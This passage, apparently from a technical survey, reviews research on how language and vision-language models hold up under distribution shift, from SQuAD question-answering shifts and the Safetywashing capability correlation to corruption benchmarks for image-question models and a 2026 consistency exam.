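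Larger versions of BERT and ALBERT did not have smaller gaps between ordinary and out-of-distribution accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues contrasted this with image classifiers, where they said size does narrow the gap. The contrast is less sharp than they suggest. Increasing a ResNet from 18 layers to 50 left its relative mCE on ImageNet-C about the same, and on many image datasets a larger network improves only as much as its ordinary accuracy predicts.

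Two other results agree with the image experiments. DistilBERT lost more accuracy than BERT on some shifts, so engineers who test a compressed model only on text similar to its training data can underestimate how much accuracy compression loses. RoBERTa was more robust than BERT Large, and one of the biggest differences between them is the amount of pretraining data.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether a model could tell when a text was unlike its training data, as ImageNet-O does for pictures. They trained models on film reviews, gave them text from other sources, and treated low confidence as an alarm. If $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to answer $y$ for text $x$, the anomaly score is

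$$-\max_y\, p(y\mid x).$$

A model that is 60% sure of its answer gives a score of −0.60, which is higher, and so more suspicious, than the −0.99 from a model that is 99% sure. The researchers set the threshold to catch 95% of the texts that were not film reviews, then counted how many film reviews were wrongly flagged. When the other texts were newsgroup posts on subjects such as motorcycles and space, the models without pretraining flagged nearly every film review. Pretrained transformers always did better than chance, but they did not separate the two kinds of text cleanly.

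Hendrycks and colleagues rejected the idea that pretraining helped simply by making models more accurate, because higher accuracy had not reliably narrowed the gap in earlier work. They offered three partial explanations: the variety of the pretraining text, its quantity, and self-supervised training, in which a model learns without labels by predicting hidden parts of its data. They noted that quantity was a problematic explanation because BERT trained on roughly 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while GloVe, the source of some of the older models' word vectors, used about 840 billion.

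The GloVe comparison shows that a large quantity of text is not sufficient, but more text may still help a model that can use it. GloVe provides only a vector for each word, and the network that combines the words is trained from scratch on the task data, whereas nearly all of BERT is pretrained. Every transformer in the study was pretrained, so the results also cannot separate the effect of pretraining from that of the transformer design.

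### Question answering and the fitted line

The second Berkeley group worked with SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages in which each answer is a phrase from the passage. The usual score, F1, measures how many words the model's answer shares with a person's. If $P$ is the share of the model's words that belong to the correct answer, and $R$ is the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave, then

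$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

In one passage, the speaker recalls a family almost big enough for a baseball team, and the model must name the sport. The correct answer is "baseball". A model that answers "full baseball team" has a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1, so its F1 score is 0.5. Researchers average these scores over all questions and report the average on a scale from 0 to 100.

*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) repeated SQuAD's procedure to build new test sets from four sources: Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. The team included Recht and Schmidt, who had built ImageNetV2 in a similar way. Each new set has between 7,900 and 10,100 questions. The researchers ran more than 100 models from SQuAD's public leaderboard on all four.

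A lower score on new questions can have three causes. Let $L_S$ be a model's error on the original test $S$ and $L_{S'}$ its error on a new test $S'$. Let $L_{\mathcal D}$ and $L_{\mathcal D'}$ be its errors on all the questions that the two sources could ever supply. Then

$$L_S-L_{S'}=(L_S-L_{\mathcal D})+(L_{\mathcal D}-L_{\mathcal D'})+(L_{\mathcal D'}-L_{S'}).$$

The first bracket reflects years of tuning models to the original test, the second reflects the distribution shift, and the third reflects chance in which questions were sampled. Chance variation was about 0.6 points on the new Wikipedia questions. Those questions come from the same source as the originals, so a large drop on them would suggest tuning. The average difference was only 1.5 points, and the newest models did not fall behind. Tuning therefore cannot explain the losses on the other three sources.

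| Source of the passages | Average loss, models (F1 points) | Average loss, people (F1 points) | Slope of the line | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

As with images, scores on the original test predicted scores under the shift well. The slope of 1.36 means that a model ten points better on SQuAD was typically 13.6 points better on Amazon reviews, so better models lost fewer points under the shift. The scoring scale may explain part of this, because the best models were already near the top of SQuAD's range, where each further point is harder to gain, and the fits used raw scores without a logit transform.

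The paper's own authors provided the human comparison. They practised on 500 questions, then answered about 1,000 from each set, and scored well above the best models on all three shifted sources. Trained people had likewise lost no accuracy on ImageNetV2. Neither the questions nor the pictures had become much harder for a careful person.

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to more than 350 models with between 11 million and 175 billion parameters. It used SQuAD as the reference test and 15 other sets of questions as the shifted tests, with sources including medical articles, film plots, trivia and English exams from China. It measured effective robustness, which is how far a model's score on a shifted test exceeds the score predicted from its SQuAD result. The prediction came from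 a line fitted to the models fine-tuned on all of SQuAD's training questions.

Most changes to the model made no difference to effective robustness. Three types of transformer followed the same line when fine-tuned in the same way. Within the BERT and GPT-2 families, where the design and pretraining text stay the same, effective robustness did not correlate strongly with size. Methods that adjust only a small share of the weights did not help, and neither did RXF and FreeLB, two methods based on adversarial training and designed to make models more robust. DeepAugment had substantially improved image networks' performance on renditions, but RXF and FreeLB brought no similar gain to language models. Fine-tuned models were more robust when they had trained on only a few examples and learned to write out the answer, instead of using an added layer to mark it in the passage.

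Models that had not been fine-tuned on SQuAD were well above the line. Some answered with no examples, and others used in-context learning, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples and the model's weights don't change. The effective robustness of GPT models fell as the number of fine-tuning examples rose from 16 to 1,024. CLIP and the networks pretrained on Google's JFT collection had also lost effective robustness during fine-tuning.

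The in-context models' advantage was a smaller drop in score under the shift, not a higher final score. The best fine-tuned model scored more than ten points above the best in-context model on SQuAD and about the same on the other 15 datasets, so someone who needed answers about film plots had no reason to prefer either. Shi and colleagues' objection to CLIP's scores also applies here, because only the fine-tuned models had trained on SQuAD. Adding a second reference test might reduce the in-context models' advantage.

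Miller and colleagues had avoided using existing datasets as shifts because such datasets also differ in how people wrote the questions. Awadalla and colleagues used 15 datasets, including NewsQA, on which human scores differ by ten points from those on SQuAD. Some of the losses they measured may therefore come from harder or vaguer questions. This matters less when comparing two models with the same SQuAD score.

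In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued that many text shifts were too mild. They introduced BOSS, a benchmark of 20 datasets for five tasks, chosen so that the shifted text differs clearly from the training text. They found three relationships between ordinary and shifted accuracy, only one of which was a straight line. Five established robustness methods did not significantly improve on ordinary fine-tuning. With enough labelled data, small fine-tuned models beat large language models on familiar text, but large models with in-context examples did better on unfamiliar text. The large models' advantage on unfamiliar text is in raw accuracy, so it does not depend on the choice of reference test.

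### Robustness scores and general capability

Hendrycks and Basart later returned to the problem of separating robustness from general ability, this time for safety benchmarks in general. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected dozens of models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They combined each model's scores into one capability score, using the weighted sum that captures the most variation between models (the first principal component). They then measured how strongly scores on each safety benchmark correlated with this capability score.

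Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with models' general capability. A company could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which researchers called safetywashing. Among robustness tests, scores on established collections of adversarial text rose with capability, but resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its own rules, did not reliably rise with it.

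A high correlation between capability and robustness scores means much the same as a close fit to Taori and colleagues' line. Once a model's capability score is known, the robustness test adds little information. The improvement in robustness can still be real for users, as it can with image classifiers that move along the line. But the correlation undermines the claim that a special robustness method, or special effort, produced the improvement. Because the correlation is calculated across whole models, it cannot show what any one training method would do to a given model.

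### Vision-language models and damaged pictures

A vision-language model answers written questions about pictures. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (Parikh, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual open design. A CLIP-type image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, and a small connecting network converts these into a form that a language model can process together with the question. Damage to the picture can mislead the encoder, but the language model may still infer the answer from the question's wording or general knowledge.

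*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, far from the strongest models of that year. It applied 42 alterations at three strengths each and seven more, such as flips, at a single strength. The alterations include most of ImageNet-C's corruptions as well as rotations, watermarks and hidden regions. The main comparison covers nine of the models on 869 questions from MMBench, where answers depend heavily on the picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which tests professional-level knowledge with ten options per question.

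They also ran each model without the pictures. If $\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}$ is the accuracy with undamaged pictures and $\text{Acc}_{\varnothing}$ the accuracy with none, the visual gain is

$$\text{VG}=\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\text{Acc}_{\varnothing},$$

and the relative corruption error is the share of this gain that a corruption destroys:

$$\text{RCE}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{VG}}\times100\%.$$

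Suppose a model scores 88% with pictures, 40% without them and 80% with blurred ones. The pictures add 48 points, and blurring them removes 8 of those points, or about 17%.

Saxena and colleagues also calculated an mCE, using Gemma-3-12B, the weakest model on clean pictures, as the baseline instead of AlexNet. The table gives the MMBench results. The third column, calculated from the second, is each model's error on clean pictures divided by Gemma's.

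| Model | Accuracy on clean pictures (%) | Clean error relative to Gemma (%) | mCE | Average share of visual gain lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4 | 79 | 77.5 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2 | 67 | 70.8 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7 | 63 | 62.9 | 3.5 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3 | 93 | 98.3 | 7.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1 | 74 | 81.2 | 6.5 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6 | 91 | 92.0 | 6.0 |
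| Molmo2-4B | 88.5 | 78 | 79.2 | 5.5 |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4 | 79 | 78.2 | 4.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3 | 100 | 100.0 | 6.4 |

The third and fourth columns are almost the same. Qwen3-VL-30B has 63% of Gemma's error on clean pictures and 62.9% on damaged ones, so its lead in mCE comes almost entirely from answering the questions better in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich found the same for the progress from AlexNet to ResNet.

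Saxena and colleagues conclude that robustness does not depend on parameter count. That is right across model families, since the 12-billion-parameter Gemma lost more of its visual gain than the smallest Qwen. Within each family, the largest model always lost the smallest share, though the margins were small and the trend had an exception among the mid-sized Qwen models. The Qwen sizes are hard to compare because the 30-billion-parameter version uses only 3 billion parameters at a time.

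On MMMU-Pro, the largest Qwen model went from first to last of the three. It lost an average of 12.1% of its visual gain when the pictures were damaged, compared with 4.7% for the middle model and −6.8% for the smallest. The smallest model therefore did slightly better with damaged pictures, but only by half a point, or fewer than three questions. Undamaged pictures had raised its accuracy by just 7.1 points, compared with 17.0 for the largest model. A model that makes little use of pictures has little accuracy to lose when they are damaged, so stability alone is a poor sign of robust vision.

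The kind of damage mattered more than how bad it looked. The strongest darkening lowered the nine models' average MMBench score by 1.6 points, while the weakest glass blur, which scrambles pixels locally, lowered it by 8.1. Resampling and elastic stretching lowered scores the most, by up to 34 points. Noise and compression usually had little effect. Saxena and colleagues suggest that the cause is the vision transformer, which divides images into patches that such distortions disrupt.

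The old results give some reason to doubt this explanation. ResNet-50, which has no patches, lost about 50 points to glass blur on ImageNet-C and only 8 to brightness changes. It differs more clearly from the newer models in its large losses to noise. The two sets of scores are hard to compare directly because the tasks and severities differ, but transformers are not the only models with a weakness to glass blur.

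Turning pictures upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points and inverting their colours lowered them by 10.1, but these results need caution because the questions and answer key stayed the same. If a question is about the colour of a car or which object is on top, the alteration changes the correct answer, and a model that describes the altered picture correctly is marked wrong. ImageNet-C's corruptions do not have this problem, because blurring a picture of a dog does not change its correct label.

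Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, concentrated on questions that corruption is likely to affect. They gave 4,000 multiple-choice questions to three small models, with the pictures damaged in 19 ways at five strengths. For each kind of damage, they measured how much a model's answer varied over the five strengths. If a question has $K$ options and the model chose option $k$ in a share $\pi_k$ of the five cases, the variation is

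$$G=\frac{K}{K-1}\Big(1-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k^2\Big).$$

With four options, a model that answers A three times and B twice has a variation of $\frac43(1-0.36-0.16)=0.64$. A model that never changes its answer has a variation of zero, even if the answer is wrong. BENCH-C consists of 849 questions selected for high variation or unusual content. Like the filter behind ImageNet-A, this selection makes failures more common than they would be in ordinary use.

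Among the 13 larger models they then tested, the most accurate lost the most accuracy. The table shows five of these models. The last column gives each model's loss as a share of its accuracy above 25%, the score expected from guessing if every question has four options.

| Model | Accuracy on clean pictures (%) | Average loss (points) | Share of accuracy kept (%) | Loss as a share of accuracy above chance (%) |
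|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emu3-Chat | 35.2 | 4.1 | 88 | 40 |
| Falcon2-VLM | 44.1 | 4.0 | 91 | 21 |
| Molmo | 56.5 | 7.2 | 87 | 23 |
| Kimi-VL | 63.0 | 9.6 | 85 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 66.7 | 11.5 | 83 | 28 |

Emu3-Chat looks almost three times as robust as Qwen2.5-VL when measured by points lost, but less robust after correcting for guessing, because its accuracy was only about ten points above chance to begin with. Comparisons between AlexNet and ResNet-50 had raised the same problem, which is worse in multiple-choice tests because a model can get a fair share of the answers right by guessing. Falcon2-VLM has the smallest loss by all three measures in the table. Qwen2.5-VL lost more points than Emu3-Chat but remained the most accurate of the five models on corrupted images.

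Over all models and corruptions, damage turned 12.0% of the answers from right to wrong and 4.8% from wrong to right, a net loss of 7.2 points. Sui and colleagues regard most of the corrections as instability, because severe damage produced more of both kinds of change. They stress that a model can lose confidence in an answer without changing it, but this effect was small on average. When the answer stayed right, confidence fell by about two percentage points.

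A large language model can compensate for some errors in a weaker vision system. *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) tested language models that questioned a smaller vision-language model and reasoned from its unreliable answers. On perception tasks, one of these vision models had a calibration error of 0.49 when used alone, meaning that its confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 49 percentage points. When a 122-billion-parameter language model questioned it, the calibration error fell to 0.22 and accuracy more than doubled.

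Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same family, but the strongest tested scored only 40% to 60% in most categories, compared with roughly 70% to 90% for people. These are raw scores, so they show that size helps with unreliable evidence but not that it adds robustness in itself. On two of the datasets, replacing the evidence with random answers lowered people's scores much more than the models'. Like the MMMU-Pro results, this suggests that the models relied partly on what they already expected the answer to be.

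Parikh and colleagues tried a relative of data augmentation. While training a vision-language model, they hide some of the picture's vectors and add noise to others. For a vector $z$ and random noise $\epsilon$, the noisy version is

$$\tilde z=(1-\tau)\,z+\tau\,\epsilon,$$

where $\tau$ is a random strength. The model must recover the undamaged features at one of its middle layers, in addition to learning to answer questions. The damage is applied to the encoder's output and not to the photograph, so the training never imitates fog or blur directly. Parikh and colleagues report higher accuracy and smaller losses under both moderate and severe corruptions modelled on ImageNet-C. The idea that training on damage can protect against damage of another kind has thus survived the change from classifiers to language models.

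### Simple questions, asked repeatedly

ImageNet-P tested whether a classifier keeps its answer as a picture changes slightly. The equivalent test for a language model rewords a question or changes a detail that should not matter. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current models from leading companies this way, using questions that most people find easy. One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

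The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes each family as an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four tries. Unlike ImageNet-P's flip rate, this score gives no credit for repeating a wrong answer.

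The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but passed only 85.8% of the families on average. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, answering 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try and passing 92.4% of families. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of families, and the weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6%. Given four tries at each question, the top five could solve every family, so they were capable of solving the questions but did so inconsistently.

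If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were random and equally likely on every question, it would pass $0.978^{16}$, or 70%, of the families. It passed 92.4%, so its errors must cluster on certain questions. A user whose work never involves those questions might hardly notice a failure, while another would meet the same one repeatedly. Average accuracy hides this difference, just as an average over fifteen corruptions can hide a collapse on one of them.

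The exam shares a weakness with ImageNet-A, because its makers chose the questions partly by testing models on them. They kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models (two from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI) got it wrong at least once in four tries. Phang and colleagues had found that such filtering especially lowers the scores of models built from the same pretrained network as the filter, so small differences between companies' scores may not mean much. The exam's filter is much milder than ImageNet-A's, though, since it could keep a question that four of the five models always got right.

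Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The best models scored higher than that, whereas people had far outscored the SQuAD models of 2020 on unfamiliar text. Many people might also fail to give sixteen correct answers in a row.

Errors of visual perception account for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions (316 of 544) include pictures. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) lists the two largest groups of errors as misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). Longer reasoning helped far less on questions with pictures than on those with text and symbols. ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R could not have revealed errors of counting or position, because they only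 require a classifier to name an object.
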